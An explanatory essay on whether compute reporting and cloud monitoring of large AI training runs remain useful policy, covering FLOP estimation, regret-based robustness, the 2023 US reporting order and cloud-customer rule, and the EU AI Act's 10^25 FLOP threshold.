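# Whether compute reporting and monitoring stay useful across AI scenarios

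## Compute reporting, cloud monitoring and what makes a policy robust

Compute reporting legally requires AI developers or data-centre owners to tell a government about large training runs, the clusters of computing power ("compute") they own, or how they use those clusters. Cloud monitoring requires companies that rent out compute to identify their customers and report certain large uses. The United States ordered the first such reports in 2023, and the European Union and California have since written training-compute thresholds into law.

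These rules work well when models that take more computing power to train are generally more capable, and when few organisations can afford the largest training runs. Either condition could fail as AI methods change, so people who expect different futures for AI disagree about whether the rules are worth having. A government that has to choose now, before anyone knows which forecast is right, needs to know how badly it would do if it guessed wrong.

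### Counting compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for speed (FLOP per second), so the two are often confused. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an NVIDIA A100, a chip for AI work, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it ran at that speed for a week. Rules about training runs are based on total operations, while rules about clusters are usually based on speed.

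For language models a short formula gives a decent estimate of the total:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from two steps. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation and uses it to compare about a dozen open models. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, it counts only the parameters active for each token.

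Take Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. On A100 chips at full rated speed, that is about 200,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 chips for ten weeks. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, so the true time would be much longer. Regulators like this measure because a developer knows both inputs to the formula before training starts and can report a run in advance.

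The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage on bulk text. Developers then fine-tune the model, for instance to make it follow instructions. Heim and Koessler (2024) say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, but they cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. They recommend counting only pre-training, because the evidence linking compute to performance is about pre-training and because downstream users fine-tune the same model repeatedly. There was no agreed standard for the count at the time, and the European Union included later stages.

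Inference compute is the operations used to run a model after training. A single answer takes very little, but the total grows with use. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, so inference compute exceeds training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B that is about 47 trillion tokens, which a popular service could plausibly reach. Developers can also deliberately use more inference compute to get better results, which is called inference scaling. In the simplest version, described in the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a developer gives a model the same prompt many times and keeps the best answer. A developer can therefore use less compute for training and more for inference, and still get an equally capable system.

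Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given capability requires. It improves as researchers find better architectures and training methods. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms improve models as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. If that pace held for three years, the four doublings would cut the compute needed to train a model as good as Llama 3.1 405B to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of what the original used.

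Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that the weaker model gains some of the stronger one's ability with less compute. Meta did something close to this within the Llama family, using the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones after pre-training. By the formula, pre-training the 8-billion-parameter model on some 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is under 2% of the larger model's total, and it excludes the compute used to train the larger model, even though the smaller one was improved with it.

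Inference scaling, better algorithms and distillation can all cause decoupling, a weakening of the link between a model's training compute and its capability.

### The original case for governing through compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early statement of the case. It argues that compute matters a great deal for the most advanced models and that governments can regulate it. Lennart Heim also co-wrote the paper on thresholds, so the two papers are not independent.

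To show that compute is important, they report that the compute used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. The amount of computation a dollar bought had doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. Companies spent the money because more compute improved their models. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found statistical regularities, called "scaling laws", in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow. Ability at any particular task improves less smoothly and sometimes seems to jump.

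The second half of the argument rests on four properties of AI hardware.

- **Detectable.** Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building with a heavy power supply. Sastry and colleagues work out that a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground, and that finding one does not reveal what runs inside it.
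- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for nothing. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking capacity. Nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team.
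- **Made by few suppliers.** One company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on lithography machines that only ASML built, and NVIDIA held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

Cloud monitoring follows fairly directly from these properties. Most AI developers rent their chips, and in 2024 three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the rental market outside China. These companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing, and those records alone can rule out some training runs. A customer who rents a thousand A100s for a week gets at most 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of what Llama 3.1 405B required. Traffic patterns also help distinguish training from serving users, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads from local storage.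 A cloud company can learn this much without opening its customers' files. Sastry and colleagues still worry about trade secrets and privacy, and they point out that a government office holding everyone's reports would be an attractive target for spies.

Under decoupling, chips would still be countable and TSMC would still dominate their manufacture, since neither fact depends on scaling laws. Detecting training runs is more fragile, because a government can only spot big ones. Sastry and colleagues say that compute governance works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre, and that long-run trends are slowly eroding all three conditions. They also say that the approach would miss small specialised models from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23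 operations to train, and a specialised model of that size could in principle be dangerous.

In their main reply to the erosion, they distinguish relative from absolute capability. The compute needed to match a given model falls every year, but the compute needed to build the best model of the day keeps rising as long as larger scale produces better models. A small number of developers would then stay ahead, and a government could regulate them through their compute. This is a sound argument for a policy aimed at the leading developers, but a much weaker one for a policy aimed at a fixed level of danger, which more and more developers will reach as costs fall.

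### Three jobs for compute data

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Allocation, which includes subsidised computing time for universities, has little to do with reporting. For the rules discussed here, it is more useful to separate three uses of compute data: triggering other duties, informing a government, and enforcing a limit. People who argue about "compute governance" often have different uses in mind, and each use requires a different strength of link between compute and capability.

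**Triggering other duties.** A law can set a compute threshold and require any developer whose model crosses it to test the model, secure it or report accidents. Heim and Koessler call this an "initial filter" and think it is the main use of thresholds. They acknowledge that the filter is rough, because training compute correlates imperfectly with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. They argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. Regulators in other fields often use rough thresholds too. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with 45 million monthly users, although platforms don't become dangerous at exactly that number.

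A trigger therefore needs a moderate link to risk, strong enough that most of the worrying models land above the line. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than catching a harmless one. If a harmless model crosses the line, tests can show that it is harmless and the regulator can lift the duties. But a dangerous model below the line is not tested, so the later, more careful stages cannot correct the error.

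**Informing a government.** This use depends least on the link between training compute and capability. Even if compute stopped predicting capability altogether, a ministry that received reports would still learn who owned the large clusters, which companies were expanding, and how fast. This knowledge, known as situational awareness, has some value even to an official who has no view on scaling laws. According to Sastry and colleagues, before the 2023 US order the government typically found out about new advanced models when the companies announced them.

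There are two limitations. The organisations of interest appear in the data only if they use enough compute. And forecasting what next year's models will be able to do from the size of next year's clusters does depend on scaling laws.

**Enforcing a limit.** A government could forbid training runs above some size, or require a licence for them. This job needs by far the strongest link between compute and capability, because the limit prevents a dangerous capability only if developers can't get it with less training compute. With the nine-month doubling again, after three years a run just under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP would produce what once took 1.6 × 10^27. The same progress would barely reduce the value of knowing who owns the clusters.

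Sastry and colleagues outline some technical means of enforcement, such as chips designed not to connect into large clusters, or chips that start a big job only after several parties have approved it. They describe these as speculative and unproven. Heim and Koessler advise against using compute alone to determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately take. They make an exception for a threshold high enough to affect only a handful of rich companies, and give the example of identity checks by the largest cloud providers.

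### Robustness and regret

If a policy's value depends on how AI develops, a government needs a way to compare policies without first deciding which forecast is right. One way is to compare their regret, which is the gap in a given scenario between the result of the chosen policy and the result of the best available one. A robust policy has small regret in every scenario considered, while a scenario-dependent policy does well in some scenarios and poorly in others.

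An example with two possible worlds shows how this works. In the coupled world, training compute still tracks capability, and in the decoupled world it does not. The government can do nothing, require compute reporting, or require capability testing, which directly tests what a model can do. The payoffs are made up, and higher is better.

| Policy | Payoff, coupled | Payoff, decoupled | Regret, coupled | Regret, decoupled |
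|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Compute reporting | 8 | −1 | 0 | 6 |
| Capability testing | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

In the coupled world the best result is 8, so testing, at 6, has a regret of 2. In the decoupled world the best result is 5. Reporting imposes a small burden there and achieves nothing, so its payoff is −1 and its regret is 6. Testing never has a regret above 2, so it is the robust choice, while reporting is scenario-dependent.

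If testing is unavailable, the best result in the decoupled world drops to 0, the payoff from doing nothing. Reporting's regrets fall to 0 and 1, while those of doing nothing are 8 and 0. Reporting becomes the robust choice, although its own payoffs are unchanged. Whether a policy is robust depends on the alternatives as well as the scenarios, so a critic who calls compute reporting fragile ought to say what the government should do instead and whether it can do it.

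If p is the probability of the coupled world, reporting has an expected payoff of 9p − 1 and testing has an expected payoff of p + 5. Reporting therefore beats testing only if p is above three quarters, but it beats doing nothing if p is above one ninth. Someone who thinks decoupling is likely can reject reporting when the alternative is testing and accept it when the alternative is doing nothing, without changing their beliefs about AI.

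It is sometimes realistic to assume that testing is unavailable. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so before a training run the choice may well be between compute data and nothing. Heim and Koessler list further problems with testing once a model exists: testers find it hard to prove that a capability is absent, small changes in wording can change the results, a developer can choose flattering tests, and a regulator may lack the staff to check any of this.

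The example also treats the policies as alternatives, but Heim and Koessler want to use them in sequence, with compute used to select models and tests used to decide what to require of them. This keeps the cost of testing down but makes testing less robust than it appears in the table. The payoff of 5 in the decoupled world assumes that the regulator finds the right models to test, and a compute threshold would miss some of them. To catch those, the regulator would need another trigger, such as an entity-based one, which applies because of a company's size, revenue or research spending, regardless of how much compute was used to train any one model.

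### The scenarios

Although two scenarios are enough for the arithmetic, evaluating policy requires more, because the link between compute and capability can weaken in several ways that undermine different rules.

1. **Compute still drives capability.** The most capable models come from the largest training runs, and few organisations can pay for those. A threshold catches roughly the models it should, and a limit on training compute has some bite.
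2. **Efficiency gains spread capability.** Each year a given capability takes less compute, so more developers reach it. The largest runs may still produce the best models. A government that watches the largest runs sees the leaders clearly and loses sight of a growing crowd behind them.
3. **Distillation copies capability.** A developer with a modest budget trains on the outputs of a strong model and gets part of its ability. Someone did carry out the large run, and a government may have a report of it, but the copy's own training compute gives little hint of what the copy can do. Access to the strong model's outputs matters more here than access to chips.
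4. **Inference scaling moves capability past training.** What a system can do depends increasingly on the compute it uses for each task. That compute still runs on chips, often in the same large data centres, so reports on clusters and cloud use could pick it up. A threshold in training FLOP would not.

These scenarios can all hold at once. Meta's 2024 models already show a little of this overlap, since the flagship was strong because of its scale and the smaller models owed some of their strength to the flagship. A government's threshold may therefore work for the few leading developers but fail for everyone else in the same year.

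## The US reporting order of 2023 and the proposed cloud-customer rule

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023, and President Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts the order as the first working example of a compute threshold. While the order was in force, the Commerce Department surveyed AI developers. It also proposed making the survey quarterly and requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs.

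### What companies had to report

The order applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. It defined these models mostly by what they could do. A dual-use foundation model was a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. One example was helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Nobody can check a model against that definition before training it, so the order told the Commerce Department to write technical conditions, and it set interim conditions based on compute. They covered:

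- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if its machines sat in one data centre and were linked at over 100 gigabits per second.

Developers above either model threshold had to describe their current and planned training. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected the weights and the training process from attackers, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until a federal standards agency had written guidance on testing, these results had to include any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and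 self-replication. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

The order put compute data to two of its three possible uses, triggering the duty to report and informing the government. These provisions did not require companies to run tests or get permission to train models.

The reporting thresholds were high for their time. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the general threshold of 10^26. AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations and would have fallen below even the threshold for biological models, so the order still missed some of the small specialised models that worried Sastry and colleagues.

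The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from companies to study whether industry can support national defence. In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department argued that makers of weapons, satellites and security software would come to rely on these models, so the government needed to know how many US companies could build them, how reliable and secure they were, and what an adversary might do with them. Most of this argument would hold even if compute stopped predicting capability, but the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would no longer be justified.

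### How the two lines fit together

A cluster at the speed line can reach the model line in about a month:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That assumes every chip always runs at full speed. At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for a large training run, the run takes about 29 days. Officials would therefore have learned from the cluster reports which companies could complete a reportable run within weeks, even if none had started one.

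A cluster below the reporting line can still complete a training run large enough to report, but it takes longer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, estimate that a developer could reach 10^26 operations in 90 days with about 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running at 34% of full speed. An H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second for the arithmetic usually used in training, so 60,000 of them are rated at about 6 × 10^19, which is below the cluster line. (By that rating, the run would take only 57 days at 34% of full speed, so their estimate is cautious.) They acknowledge that the cluster line would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models. The developer would still have had to report the run, so the gap matters mainly when a developer fails to report and officials need another way to find out.

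### The survey and its end

On January 26, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop models of this kind. The Bureau later confirmed in the Federal Register that it had collected information through the survey, but it did not say how many companies replied or what they reported. The Defense Production Act keeps survey answers confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether officials learned much they didn't already know. Because the Bureau chose the recipients, it could use the survey to learn more about known developers but was unlikely to discover an unknown one.

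In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a standing quarterly duty, with somewhat different conditions.

| | Interim conditions, 2023 | Proposed survey, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations; "training" includes fine-tuning |
| Biological models | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, "without sparsity" |
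| Links between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Place | A single data centre | No such condition |

Sparsity is a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this allows. Excluding it made clear which speed figure a cluster owner should use. The draft counted fine-tuning as training, but it did not specify whether a developer should add the operations from pre-training and later stages together when comparing a model with the reporting threshold. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning could have concluded that its model was either above or below the threshold.

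Each quarter, companies would have told the Bureau about any reportable run or cluster planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions about security, test results and ownership of the weights, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

The reporting burden looks small. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The agency was estimating the burden of its own rule, but even several times as much would be minor for companies that could afford such runs. The Bureau also thought it possible that no company exceeded the thresholds yet, and it noted that the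 line was above "all or virtually all models in use".

Some commenters objected to thresholds based on compute, including Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank (*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*). AGORA, a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*). President Trump rescinded the underlying order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). State laws, including California's, kept the 10^26 threshold.

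Federal policy then moved towards voluntary access to finished models. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release. An earlier outline had suggested 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text rules out licensing. Officials can then test what a model does, which they can't learn from a compute report, but they get access only if the company agrees and only after training has finished. The quarterly survey would have given them notice of a training run up to six months before it began.

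### The proposed rule on cloud customers

Executive Order 14110 dealt with cloud companies under a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. Biden relied on an emergency that had been in force since 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. In a message to Congress (*House Document 118-75*), he described the cloud provisions as record-keeping and reporting duties concerning foreign users and resellers. Because of this legal basis, the rule would not have covered training by American customers, which was its largest limitation.

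The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came out on January 29, 2024, and had two main parts.

The first part of the proposed rule would require US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, whatever the size of the account. A company would collect names, addresses, payment details, contact details and IP addresses from everyone who applied for an account, and verify the identity of those who were foreign. For organisations, it would also have to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of the organisation or exercised substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have the same duties, but the draft did not count a US company's foreign subsidiaries as US providers.

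The second would require a cloud company to report, within 15 days, a deal with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's arrangements for securing the weights. A US company that invested in a foreign developer and paid partly in cloud credits would also have to report the deal once it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train such a model.

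The duty to report depended on "knowledge", which the draft defined to include awareness that a fact was highly probable. A cloud company could not avoid the duty by deliberately ignoring the facts, but it did not have to inspect its customers' files. The Commerce Department would decide separately which models counted, and could revise the technical conditions without rewriting the whole rule. Until it set those conditions, the executive order's interim test applied, which required both 10^26 training operations and a cluster in a single data centre capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. The 60,000-chip run in Heim and colleagues' estimate would not have met that test, because its cluster was too slow.

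Under the rule, the Commerce Department could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in particular countries, if it found a pattern of malicious cyber activity. A large training run was not grounds for a restriction or ban. Heim and colleagues point out that the government had no explicit authority to make a cloud company stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might later misuse it.

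The Bureau had not finished the rule when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on an older order, which Trump signed on January 19, 2021. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department still intends to complete the identity-check part of the rule.

Two bills in Congress, neither of them law in early 2026, also address foreign access to chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the government apply export controls when a foreign company uses a restricted chip over the internet, as it already can when someone ships the chip abroad. This bill would let the government refuse access, so it is more an enforcement measure than a reporting one. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying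 their location. Knowing where chips are would be useful in any of the four scenarios, but it would not show what anyone was doing with them.

### What a cloud company can see

A cloud company's reports are limited by what it knows about its customers. Heim and colleagues examined this by interviewing six providers and reviewing privacy policies and technical research. They favour such reporting, as did Heim's co-authors on the earlier papers, but they are fairly candid about its limits.

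| Data | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be; a customer can fake much of this |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most operations the customer could have used; very hard to falsify |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training |
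| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | A closer estimate of the operations used |
| Code, data and model settings | Normally no | What the model is and what it learned from |

A provider can use billing records to work out the most operations a customer could have used, but not what the operations were for. To identify a large training run, it has to look for signs such as tens of thousands of chips kept steadily busy with regular patterns of traffic among them.

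In one project, researchers trained software to recognise such patterns, and it distinguished AI jobs of ten model types with 95% accuracy, using technical records from over 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues urge caution because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, the hardware varied little, and a 5% error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator. Suppose a provider has 2,000 large jobs, of which 20 are reportable training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of the reportable runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag 19 of the 20 reportable runs and 99 of the other 1,980 jobs, so about five out of six flags would be false alarms. The provider can reduce false alarms by first ruling out customers with too few chips for a reportable run, then asking the rest what they are doing.

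All of this is harder when a customer wants to hide a training run. Heim and colleagues compare hiding a run to splitting up bank transfers to avoid automatic reports, and they list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. Even when customers are honest, a provider's records are less informative than they seem in three situations.

**Customers who mostly run models.** A customer who rents a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second and runs it at 40% of full speed uses about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. That is more than twelve times the training threshold of 10^26, though the customer may not have trained anything. As inference compute grows, more customers will pass 10^26 this way, and providers will learn less from total usage about who is training. They will then have to rely on the less certain technical signals. Those can also be ambiguous, because in some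 fine-tuning the model generates many answers and learns from the best ones, and much of that work looks like inference.

The records still have some value here. Heim and colleagues note that inference compute indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. But the proposed rule would have required reports only on training, so a foreign customer could have run an existing model on a very large US cluster, and the cloud company would have recorded the customer's identity without having to report the activity.

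Spreading training over several sites makes no difference to a developer's own report, because the 10^26 threshold applies to total operations wherever they take place. It does affect cluster reports. The interim conditions counted only machines in a single data centre, so two linked buildings could each fall below the cluster threshold. The 2024 proposal dropped that condition and relied on link speed instead, so it would have counted several buildings as one cluster only if the links between them were fast enough.

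A cloud company can add up a customer's use across its own sites, but it cannot see what the customer rents elsewhere. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report in a standard format so that someone can combine the records. They also suggest tracking how fast a customer uses compute, not just the total, since a high rate can show that a customer is on course for a reportable run even when no single provider sees all of it. Both ideas need a government office to receive and compare the records. The draft rule covered only foreign customers, so it would have given that office only some of them.

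Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. The proposed rule would not have required reports on that training, because no foreign customer was involved. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal computing division, so that a developer cannot avoid them by calling its use internal. That would close the legal gap but would not provide an independent check, because the same company would both report its training and confirm the report. When a developer rents a cluster, the cluster's owner has its own records and, if the law is well designed, faces its own penalties for misreporting.

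This weakness affects the companies that matter most, because Heim and colleagues say that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. To check these developers, a government needs evidence from outside the company, such as records of chip sales or of a site's power supply. A cluster report gives inspectors a location and a stated capacity to compare with that evidence.

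### The order and the rule in the four scenarios

If compute still drives capability, the order did roughly what its drafters wanted. A handful of rich companies would have reported their largest training runs in advance. The cloud rule would have added foreign developers who rented compute from US companies, and extending it to American customers, as Heim and colleagues propose, would have let officials check some of the developers' own reports. The main problem in this scenario is that the reporting threshold stays fixed while training compute grows. If training compute kept doubling every six months, a developer whose largest run matched that of Llama 3.1 405B would cross 10^26 operations in about eight months. Officials would then receive more reports each year, which is manageable when developers only have to provide information.

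Efficiency gains create a more awkward problem because they are a reason to lower the reporting threshold, while growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise it. The Bureau expected that updating the thresholds might limit the number of extra companies covered, which implies raising them. Heim and colleagues want regulators to keep re-evaluating the threshold as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train powerful models. A higher threshold keeps the survey small and focused on the leaders but misses the developers who are catching up, while a lower one covers many more companies, most of them harmless. Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department do either, which leaves open which group the government most needs to know about. The cluster reports avoid part of this dilemma because the owner of a 10^20 cluster has the same computing power however much compute a given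 capability requires.

The cloud rule was worded more flexibly. Its definition also covered models with other "technical parameters of concern", so the Commerce Department could have added conditions unrelated to compute. Cloud companies would have struggled to apply such conditions, because they can see which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much traffic passes between them, but they would have to ask the customer about a model's design or training data. Heim and colleagues hope that special hardware will one day let customers prove such facts without revealing their code, but nobody had fully tested these methods in commercial use.

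Under inference scaling, cluster reports would remain more useful than reports of training runs, but they would probably still miss some inference capacity. Running a model often requires only a small group of chips to work closely together, so an operator can spread copies over many sites that each fall below the reporting threshold for clusters. If the operator rents those sites, cloud records cover them too. A government could track inference by asking for each customer's total use, but neither of the 2024 proposals did this.

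With distillation, the order would have covered the original large training run but not the copy. Its security questions concerned theft of the weights, which a developer who trains on a model's outputs does not need. The cloud company would have seen a modest training job, well below any threshold, with no sign of where the training data came from. The cloud rule's reporting requirement would therefore have failed, while its identity checks would still have worked because they applied to every foreign account regardless of size. Investigators could not have used those checks to detect a dangerous copy in advance, but they could later have used them to trace who rented the chips.

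The identity checks are also the most criticized part of the rule. In comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2021, some respondents doubted that the checks would stop skilled attackers, who know how to get around them, and most expected the checks to burden cloud companies. Heim and colleagues report similar criticism, along with worries about privacy and lost business, and they limit their own proposal to customers who use compute at the scale of the most advanced models. This limit makes the scheme cheaper and less intrusive, but a developer who distils a strong model on a small cluster would no longer appear in the records.

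## The European Union's 10^25 threshold

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its main training-compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the US order. The threshold applies to any developer who offers a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The Act also allows for the possibility that compute will become a worse guide to capability. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model should not be subject to the duties that follow. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold itself.

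### Two lines

The Act's lighter duties apply to "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

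The test is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can qualify. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those who release a model openly and free of charge do not have to keep the documentation.

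Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act classifies such a model as having "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its rated speed performs 10^23 floating-point operations in about seven hours and 10^25 in about 29 days. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a 10^25 run at tens of millions of euros. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the 10^25 threshold, while the 8-billion-parameter version was trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations.

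### Notification and rebuttal

A developer has to estimate its total before the large pre-training run begins. If it expects to pass 10^25, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, state the figure to two significant digits and explain how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the total for as long as it works on the model, because later training can push it over the threshold. The Commission should therefore learn of most qualifying runs before the model exists, as US officials would have through the quarterly survey.

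The developer can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer, who should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. Safeguards are not a valid argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and stop only if it accepts the developer's arguments. If the facts later change, the developer has to notify the Commission again.

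The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and says explicitly that this standard is not a fixed level of capability. A developer just above 10^25 therefore has a better case each year as the leading models improve, even if its model could do as much harm as the leading model of two years earlier.

### Modifying someone else's model

Many European companies adapt existing models rather than train their own from scratch. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that these companies should not carry all the obligations for a small modification. The guidelines therefore treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original had systemic risk, the new model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

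A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. For large models whose developers publish their compute, the one-third cutoff can exceed the systemic-risk threshold itself. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's total is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model without reaching the cutoff.

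The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and calls the rule forward-looking. Because fine-tuning takes little compute relative to the improvement it can bring, a company can greatly change what a model can do without becoming its provider.

### What counts towards the total

The general rule is that a developer counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines settle some of the harder cases.

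| Compute used for | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer discards | Yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
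| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

The list has no separate entry for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a scoring method rates them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. The general rules cover most of the compute involved. Compute used to adjust the model counts because it changes the model's parameters, and compute used to produce the answers appears to count as generating private synthetic data. Compute used to train a separate scoring model does not count.

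Whether the compute used to generate discarded answers counts can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. For example, pre-training a hypothetical model with 80 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer then has the model generate 10 trillion tokens of answers, at two operations per parameter per token, and trains it on the best trillion. The total is about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP if the discarded answers count and 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP if they don't.

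- Generating all the answers: 2 × (8 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.6 × 10^24
- Training on the best tenth: 6 × (8 × 10^10) × 10^12 ≈ 0.5 × 10^24
- Total with pre-training: about 1.07 × 10^25

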